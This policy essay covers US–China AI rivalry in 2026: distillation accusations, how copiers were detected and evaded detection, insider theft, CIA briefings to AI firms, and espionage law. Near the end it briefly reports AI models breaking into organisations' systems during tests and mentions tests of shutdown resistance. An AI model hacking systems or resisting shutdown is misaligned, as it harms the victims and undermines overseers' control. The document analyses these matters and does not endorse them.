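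On 16 April, the House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). The summary accuses China of extracting American capabilities through "industrial-scale fraud", but its other findings and most of the bills it recommends concern chips and the machines that make them.

A week later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal departments a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He named no companies. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as Asia Times reported. He promised to share information with American laboratories and to "explore a range of measures" against those responsible.

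The accusations became more specific over the following months.

| Date in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Evidence made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | 16 million exchanges, 24,000 accounts, and how Anthropic traced them |
| 23 April | Kratsios | Unnamed entities, mainly in China | "Tens of thousands" of proxy accounts |
| 24 June (letter reported) | Anthropic | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges, 25,000 accounts |
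| 22 July | Kratsios | Moonshot | None beyond "we have information" |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA, the US cyber-defence agency | Those four companies, StepFun and Z.ai | Lists of the models copied and the methods used |

These figures come from the accusers, and no independent party has published a check of them. The evidence that copying took place is still fairly strong, because several companies described similar behaviour and some Chinese sources agree with them. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), for example, cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese laboratories use distillation as a shortcut.

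It is much harder to show how far copying explains Chinese progress. In September the three agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They also said DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model was misleading because it left out the cost of the copied data. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on data gathered from the web and did not intentionally use OpenAI's outputs.

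U.S. agencies linked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 to copying from GPT-5 and other American models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But DeepSeek had released both models by January 2025, seven months before GPT-5 went on sale. Copying from GPT-5 could have improved later versions, but it can't have made the original V3 and R1 cheaper.

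In July, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5 only from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July. Moonshot released K3 in mid-July, so it would have had about three weeks of access at most. That is enough time to refine a model late in training, but not to build one.

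### China's reply

China answered the September advisory within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed Chinese progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

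The agencies named companies, models and methods, but they did not publish the records that would let an outsider confirm their claims. Chen and Li (2026) therefore go too far in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a Global Times article, when they write that the agencies provided no evidence. They also cite a July statement by China's Commerce Ministry that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Authors, artists and publishers are suing American laboratories, accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission.

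Despite these exchanges, both governments accept that distillation can be legitimate. In July Kratsios said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). He objected to covertly copying a competitor's model. The Commerce Ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address the American charge about fake accounts, which in turn doesn't address the complaint about double standards.

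The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which SecureWorld described as an inference rather than a documented finding. Awareness alone would not show that China broke its 2015 promise not to knowingly support cyber-enabled theft for commercial gain.

In April, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had made a more developed Chinese argument in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. She argued that Washington had turned a dispute about technical methods and intellectual property into one about national security, partly because the gap between the two countries was narrowing. In her account, American companies then decide who gets advanced AI and can use security to raise barriers against rivals, while poorer countries that can't build their own systems have to accept the companies' rules.

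Anthropic's conduct gives Xiao's argument some support. In its May policy paper, the company cited distillation to argue for tighter chip controls and a 12-to-24-month lead over China, which would also help its business. The accusations could still be true even though Anthropic may benefit from them, and Xiao did not deny them. She criticised their use and left open whether they were "fully substantiated".

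### Theft from inside companies

In January 2026 a federal court in California convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had downloaded thousands of pages of Google's files on its AI chips and model-training software, then uploaded them to a personal account, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. At the time, he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies and starting one of his own. Toner described him as the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

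His conviction rests on firmer evidence than the distillation claims, because prosecutors had to present their proof in court, where his lawyers could challenge it. The case also shows that much of what is worth stealing is something other than a model. Chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory, but Toner noted that a secret about training methods may fit in a single sentence, which an employee can remember.

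On 21 July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with such threats. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. The White House had told its agencies to help protect AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it, as it had for quantum research, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

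Public debate often confuses theft with distillation. Kratsios's memo concerned proxy accounts, but the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreigners "cracking into" American networks. Anthropic calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage" in its policy paper, but also asks for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. Theft and distillation need different defences. Tighter control of internal files might have stopped Linwei Ding, but it wouldn't stop someone who needs only a customer account to distil a model.

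### What an accusation reveals

An accuser gives up some secrecy in the hope of deterring the accused and winning support. The day after the Kratsios memo, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about distilled Chinese models and "lay the groundwork" for further action. The cable, seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*, also mentioned a formal message to Beijing. China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander".

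Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for distillation attacks. Governments usually base sanctions on evidence they don't disclose, so a public record would let Congress and allies judge the case. The bill would allow but not require the president to impose sanctions, which would leave room to bargain with a company that stopped its attacks.

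Accusations alone don't seem to have deterred much. Anthropic dated the Alibaba campaign from 22 April to 5 June. It began two months after the company's first public accusation, continued for six weeks after the White House memo, and involved more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined. The threat of punishment was also weak. In June, the US government was due to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report cited in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

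The accused can also learn from a detailed accusation how to avoid detection. In February Anthropic disclosed that it had noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This was risky to reveal by Green and Long's test, because a laboratory can change how it pays and remove identifying metadata. In September the agencies reported that Chinese companies were removing such metadata automatically, though nobody has shown that they learned to do so from Anthropic.

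Copiers would find it harder to hide the volume and repetition of their requests, because they need a lot of data about the same skills. But Anthropic's figures for Alibaba imply an average of only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might make. Anthropic had to compare thousands of accounts to see the pattern, and revealing that it can do this is safer than revealing the clues about payments.

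Kratsios revealed much less in July, when he said only "we have information". Truman similarly announced the Soviet atomic test without explaining how the United States had detected it. But Truman's claim was easier to believe, because other countries could also collect dust from the explosion. Outsiders have no similar way to check what Moonshot asked Claude.

In the September advisory, the agencies also suggested that companies give worse answers to suspected copiers without telling them, because copiers who knew would switch to another route. Publishing this suggestion alerted copiers to the tactic.

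A company that accuses a rival of copying its model also admits that it failed to protect the model. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it accused Alibaba, and Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that the dispute raised the question of whether a leading laboratory can defend its advantage. An accusation may also attract customers to the copy, since those who hear that K3 imitates Fable may conclude that K3 can do similar work for less. Kratsios's remark that copied models fall short of the original helps counter that impression.

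### Slower copying and its price

The best evidence that tighter controls work comes from unnamed people who told Reuters in November that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month. One of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). If that person is right, Z.ai had relied on distillation enough that losing it contributed to the delay. But this is one anonymous account, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November. New American limits on computing abroad, which took effect on 19 November, could delay GLM-5.5 further.

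Stronger safeguards can also reduce a company's sales by blocking some ordinary customers. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits can expose a model's reasoning, but a programmer might also make them for an innocent reason. Uren observed that the June shutdown of Fable 5 probably prevented copying, but only because nobody could use the model.

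Anything less than a shutdown leaves room for a grey market. Professors, students and programmers in China buy access to Claude from resellers at 70–90% below the official price. Some resellers save the conversations and sell them to Chinese laboratories, which can train on Claude's answers without contacting Anthropic.

Stricter security can make hiring harder too. Toner wanted companies to be able to vet and monitor staff who handle sensitive secrets, though state employment laws may discourage this. She also warned against broad measures aimed at immigrants, because American laboratories depend heavily on foreign researchers. A company that excluded Chinese nationals because of the Linwei Ding case would lose many people who have never stolen anything.

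Outside researchers can look much like copiers because they also send many similar questions. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education and security research because fraudsters often used them. The agencies recommended that a company tell legitimate researchers when it alters the answers they receive, but the company first has to recognise them as legitimate. A researcher mistaken for a copier could unknowingly publish results that make the model look weaker than it is.

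Toner did not think tighter security should stop companies from reporting test results to the government, and she wanted companies to share more with one another. They share some information about distillation attacks, but their lawyers advise them to limit it because sharing might break competition law. As a result, a copier blocked by one company may find another that hasn't been warned.

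## Intelligence norms and the CIA briefings to AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was giving leading American AI companies some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China. Three unnamed US officials, one current and two former, told the newspaper that the aim was to help the companies keep their lead. According to Stan, the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where Chinese work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are targeting.

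One of the former officials said the CIA had set up a new unit for the briefings, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The current official and a former one said the briefings went to Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, could not confirm this list or establish how much detail the companies receive. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or did not respond. The current official said Congress knew about the arrangement.

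China's Foreign Ministry responded the next day, when a Bloomberg reporter asked about the story. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on December 9, 2026* records Mao as saying that Beijing was "gravely concerned". She accused US intelligence agencies of having "mischaracterized competition as a security issue" and of stealing other countries' trade secrets. The Post's sources had said that the CIA was sharing intelligence, but not whether it included stolen trade secrets.

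### International law on peacetime spying

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that peacetime cyber-espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method might. For example, a spy who damages a hospital's computers while copying files might violate the other country's sovereignty. Separate treaty rules protect embassies' papers and communications.

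China's Commerce Ministry has accused the United States of violating international trade rules by spying on Chinese companies. A violation would be hard to prove. A blog post published by the Russian International Affairs Council argues that economic espionage does not clearly breach any World Trade Organization agreement, because the organization's rules guide what members do inside their own territories. The United States has to protect a Chinese company's secrets from theft in California, but it is much less clear that the rules restrict American spying in Hangzhou.

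National laws are stricter, but each country writes them to serve its own interests. The US statute on economic espionage and trade secret theft exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" by an American government body (The Diplomat, 2015). A CIA officer who obtains a Chinese laboratory's secrets may therefore commit no crime under that statute, while the employee who supplied them could be prosecuted in China.

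### The American rule on trade secrets

American officials have long said that their agencies spy for the government and not for companies. President Obama made this a written rule in January 2014 in Presidential Policy Directive 28. He issued it after Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents that appeared to show the agency collecting intelligence on foreign businesses. In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of the directive with Executive Order 14086, which keeps the rule.

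The order bars agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets "to afford a competitive advantage to United States companies". They may collect it only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. The NSA could therefore intercept a Chinese chipmaker's emails to find out whether its chips were going into missiles, but not to help Nvidia undercut its prices.

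The order covers only signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other electronic data, so it does not directly govern what a human source tells a CIA officer. It also restricts why agencies may collect trade secrets but has no express rule on what they may do with secrets collected for a permitted reason. American officials have described the policy more broadly. One, quoted by The Diplomat, said that as a general rule the government does not take "information from other people's companies to provide it to our own companies".

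An executive order binds the agencies, but a president can amend or revoke it without congressional approval. A Chinese company that suspected a breach would have no practical way to enforce the order.

### The 2015 commitment

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The commitment explicitly covered trade secrets and other confidential business information. In November G20 leaders adopted similar language at their summit in Turkey.

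The commitment covers only theft by computer, so a government that bribed an engineer to photograph documents would not clearly break it. To count as a violation, the theft must also have a commercial purpose, which is hard to prove when the same technology has military uses. The commitment is a political promise rather than a treaty, with no inspectors or penalties.

The evidence that China kept its 2015 promise is mixed for the first year and weak after that. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups it believed were based in China, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. By 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that neither China nor the G20 has renewed the 2015 pledges and finds no evidence that Chinese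 economic espionage has receded. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, argues that Beijing still coordinates spies, hackers and nominally private companies to steal technology. He considers insiders the most damaging route, one the 2015 promise hardly covers.

Most of this evidence comes from American officials, companies and think tanks, and China denies stealing trade secrets. American compliance is even harder to judge. The Snowden documents suggested that the NSA had spied on foreign businesses, but such spying would not by itself break a rule about why governments spy. The Post's report is more serious because it describes American companies receiving the results.

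Lawfare's article goes further and denies that an international norm against commercial espionage ever existed. Reports that allies such as France and Israel have also spied on American companies give this view some support. But governments endorsed the norm in 2015, and China still appeals to the American version of it, so it has some diplomatic value even if it has done little to change behaviour.

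### How China views the distinction

The Chinese government set out its position three months before the Post's report, after CIA deputy director Michael Ellis spoke publicly on 8 September. According to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), Ellis said that the United States was conducting a broader range of espionage against China. He reportedly argued that information held by Chinese AI, semiconductor and biotechnology companies could count as intelligence for the CIA because the two countries' rivalry is economic. The article noted that the New York Times had called such openness "rare". CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) said more cautiously that Ellis had "implied" that American agencies were spying on Beijing.

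On 11 September, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of exposing "the bandit logic of hegemony in broad daylight", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). In its full Chinese-language statement, the ministry cited the 2014 directive and the 2022 order. It argued that Washington was ignoring a limit it had set for itself while accusing others of theft.

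The ministry blurred the important difference between targeting Chinese AI companies and briefing American ones. The American rule has always allowed agencies to spy on foreign companies for national security, so Ellis could name Chinese AI companies as targets without announcing a breach of it. The ministry's complaint would be much stronger against the briefings, because their reported aim is to help American companies stay ahead.

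Chinese officials also have reason to think that the distinction between spying for the government and spying to help companies favours the United States. American laboratories are privately owned, so Washington can describe its own spying as government business and Chinese spying as help for companies. In China, large companies ultimately answer to the state, so the two kinds of spying are harder to separate. American officials also use this state control to justify spying on those companies.

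Even so, the ministry accused Washington of hypocrisy rather than rejecting the rule. Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026) translated Mao's December complaint as being about "blurring the boundary between security and competition". Both statements imply that there is a boundary and that the United States has crossed it.

### Whether the briefings break the rules

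Nobody outside the arrangement knows how detailed the briefings are, so the following table considers four kinds of information that a company might receive.

| Example | What the company gains | Fit with Executive Order 14086 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese spies are trying to recruit its staff | It can protect its own work | Consistent |
| The Chinese government is moving chips from one laboratory to another | It can plan for stronger or weaker competition | Probably consistent if the CIA collected this for policymakers |
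| A Chinese laboratory's new training method keeps failing | It can avoid the same mistake | Doubtful |
| The details of a method that a Chinese laboratory has kept secret | It can copy the method | Very hard to justify |

Warnings about threats are the easiest briefings to defend, because a company that acts on one keeps its existing advantage without learning anything about a competitor's products. American agencies already brief companies regularly about cyber threats to their intellectual property, often hiding the source of the intelligence. *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, asks the government to give AI laboratories classified intelligence on hackers, disloyal insiders and distillation, arguing that no private company can match the resources of a hostile state.

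Even cyber-threat briefings can have some commercial value, because a lab that learned which of its projects Chinese spies most wanted might also infer which ones Chinese labs lacked. The current official told the Post that it was open to debate whether such briefings gave companies an edge.

Reports on where China is struggling are harder to defend, because knowing about a competitor's failures can save a great deal of research. In 1940 Fermi kept a single measurement of carbon secret, and German physicists gave up on carbon, which would have worked. An AI laboratory could put its own chips to better use if it learned, even without seeing any code or weights, that a Chinese competitor had used thousands of chips for three months on an approach that failed.

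A general remark about China's difficulties may add little to what companies can already read. A briefing that only confirmed Reuters' story about the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 would hardly give them a competitive advantage, but one that explained which part of the training had failed might.

#### The arguments a government could make

The CIA declined to say how the briefings fit with the 2022 order. Its lawyers could argue that the agency collected the intelligence to inform the president and only later decided to share it. They could also point out that the intelligence came from a human source, which would put it outside an order on signals intelligence. With these arguments, the CIA might satisfy the wording of the order, but it would abandon the broader policy that American officials have described to other countries for years. Former officials and journalists have taken that policy to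 cover sharing intelligence too. For instance, Anadolu Agency's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026) summarised the Post as reporting a departure from that policy.

A more ambitious defence would rely on the national security exception. The government could argue that the armed forces depend on American companies' models, so helping those companies lead in AI is a security measure. There is a precedent from the Cold War, when the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and gave them to American defence contractors, who used them to design better aircraft and missiles.

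A CIA study of government spying for commercial gain explains why the agency considered it acceptable to give intelligence to defence contractors. A contractor might need the intelligence to develop a particular weapon, but it had already won the contract and secured its profit. AI companies don't fit this description well. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the Defense Department, but they use much the same research to build products for law firms and programmers around the world. Intelligence that improved a military model would probably improve the commercial one as well. If a lead in AI counts as national security in itself, agencies could justify almost any help to these companies, and the ban on commercial spying would no longer restrain them in this field.

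The 2015 commitment would apply only if the United States had hacked to steal confidential business information and had done so to help its companies. The Post's sources reportedly described that aim, but accounts of the report do not show how the CIA obtained its intelligence. China has little basis in international law for objecting to the sharing itself. On the available evidence, the briefings are hardest to reconcile with America's own policy, and their legality would depend on details that remain secret.

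### Cohen's case for ending the ban

In October, two months before the Post's report, David Cohen, who was deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, called for the government to share such intelligence openly and lawfully. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Case for Economic Espionage* (Cohen, 2026), he proposed that the government formally lift the ban, collect foreign companies' commercial secrets, and give them to American firms working on frontier technologies.

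Cohen traces the idea to the founding of the United States, when states and the new republic paid bounties to people who stole technology from Britain. In the early 1970s, the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to carmakers in Detroit, which faced growing competition from Japan. The president's intelligence advisory board rejected the plan as "inappropriate". Later that decade, Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, raised the idea of economic espionage inside the agency and met strong resistance. In the early 1990s, a CIA officer told the director, Robert Gates, that he would give his life for his country "but not for a company". A government commission supported the ban again in 1996.

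Cohen thinks the ban made sense when government programmes produced most of the technology important to national security, and when the United States had more secrets to lose than to gain. Today private companies make many of the advances that matter for security, and China is challenging the American lead or has erased it in some fields. He argues that the United States "has tilted the playing field against itself" by holding back while others spy. He cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which counted 224 incidents of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States from 2000 to 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

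Cohen would keep some limits. The United States would spy for commercial purposes only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would share the results only in specified fields of frontier technology, according to *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026), an account of a South China Morning Post article by the Chinese news site 观察者网. Cohen's essay also calls for rules to preserve competition and to stop officials from using the intelligence for partisan or personal gain.

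His essay also makes the CIA's reported briefings harder to defend. Cohen, who knows the agency's rules well, thought the government had to lift the ban before it could adopt a full strategy of passing commercial secrets to companies. The Trump administration had not lifted it by late October. If the CIA was sharing such secrets by December, it may have adopted part of his policy without the public rules he wanted.

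His argument about changing circumstances is weakest for AI. The published estimates still put American models three to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so American laboratories probably still have more to lose from unrestricted spying than to gain. But if China is already stealing whatever it can, the United States might lose little by ending its own restraint. How much it would lose depends on how much more China would do in response.

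### Objections to helping companies

China's Commerce Ministry threatened in September to retaliate, saying it would use the Counter-Espionage Law and other laws to punish illegal acts and protect Chinese companies. Chinese investigators could question or detain employees of American firms in China, including people who had never dealt with the CIA. On 26 October the ministry also published draft rules to protect trade secrets against foreign organisations. It may have planned the rules before Ellis spoke, but American officials had given it an easy justification for them.

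Choosing which companies to brief would also be difficult. Peter Chase, a former American diplomat quoted by 观察者网, warned that a government with something valuable to give away invites corruption, and that deciding who gets it could become a mess. The five companies named to the Post did not include Amazon, which also develops AI models. A small start-up would be even less likely to be included. A company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was, might also learn something important about its Chinese competitors that it could not lawfully tell investors.

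Some supporters of closer cooperation accept these risks. In a March report on slowing China's technological advance, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, recommended that the government share intelligence on foreign commercial actors with American companies. Giving every qualifying company the same briefing could reduce favouritism, but more recipients would make a leak more likely.

A leak could endanger the CIA's sources. Perhaps only a few dozen people know why a training run failed at a Chinese laboratory. If an American company suddenly dropped the method used in that run, or if a colleague repeated the briefing at a conference, Chinese investigators could start looking for the person who talked. OpenAI changed its research plans within about a day of hearing rumours about the Navier–Stokes problem, which suggests that such information can quickly change what a company does. By Green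 and Long's reasoning, the CIA should be most reluctant to expose a source inside a Chinese laboratory, because such a source would be hard to replace.

The Post's sources may already have done some of this damage. Chinese counterintelligence officers now have reason to believe that the CIA knows where Chinese laboratories are struggling. They could respond by restricting travel further or telling fewer employees about setbacks. They could also feed false stories to suspected informants, as the Pentagon allegedly did to mislead the KGB about stealth aircraft. An American laboratory would struggle to detect a false story because it would not know the source.

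The United States could also lose much of its argument against Chinese theft. In 2026 it convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's secrets and told its diplomats to warn other governments about Chinese distillation. Those governments may listen less if they believe the CIA steals secrets for OpenAI. The effect on Beijing would be smaller, since American accusations have done little to change its behaviour.

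Chase also worried about damage to intellectual property protection, which relies on companies disclosing secrets to governments that promise to protect them. He asked who would apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology and giving it to other companies. Patents are a weak example, because applications eventually become public, but regulators do receive information that companies want to keep secret. A foreign laboratory would have more reason to refuse an American request to test an unreleased model if it thought the results might reach its competitors.

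The briefings could also affect how fast the companies race. If the CIA told five laboratories that a Chinese competitor was close to a breakthrough, all five might take fewer precautions. News that the competitor was stuck could make it easier for them to slow down. Officials therefore influence the race by choosing what to report, whether or not they intend to, and nobody outside the briefings can check whether they exaggerate the threat.

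### The US–China AI dialogue

The two governments can also tell each other about AI directly, at least in principle. Their officials held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi discussed AI safeguards with President Trump in May 2026, and AI was among the topics when Chinese and American trade officials met in New York in September, according to Global Times.

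On 8 December, Ma wrote that the two countries had "previously agreed to establish a dialogue on AI" to exchange views on its risks and benefits. Ma gave no date for a first meeting and did not name the officials who would lead the dialogue. By early December, there was little public sign that it had begun regular work.

John Quelch, the American president of Duke Kunshan University in China, told the newspaper that the two countries could cooperate on risk assessment, model testing, technical standards and ways to communicate about serious incidents. Communication about incidents looks like the most useful place to start. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's systems during a test, as Anthropic's models had done to three organisations, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick private message could explain what had happened and tell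 the victim how to stop it.

The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. For AI, the governments would need to agree on what counts as serious and keep a contact available at all hours. A message could give the time of the incident, the systems affected and the steps needed to contain it. It would not need to include the model's size, its training methods or its performance on other tasks.

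Those omissions would matter because, unlike the confidential warnings in Ding's model, the message would go to the rival's government, which might pass any sign of unexpected progress on to its own laboratories. A message limited to the accident and its remedy would give those laboratories less reason to speed up.

Governments could share some test methods more safely than others. A test of whether a model resists being shut down would help both countries, and neither would gain much by hiding how the test works. Concordia AI ran a test of this kind on a DeepSeek model in November. If the two governments agreed on a test, each could run it on its own country's models and report only whether it had found a serious problem. Tests of hacking ability are more sensitive, because the tasks may reveal what a government worries about.

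The CIA briefings make even limited exchanges harder. A Chinese official who reports an accident at a laboratory in Beijing now has reason to suspect that OpenAI and Google will hear about it within days. The two governments could promise not to pass information from the dialogue to companies except when a company needs it to stop an immediate danger. Neither could fully verify the other's compliance, but each could start by reporting incidents it expects to become public anyway and see whether the other keeps its word.
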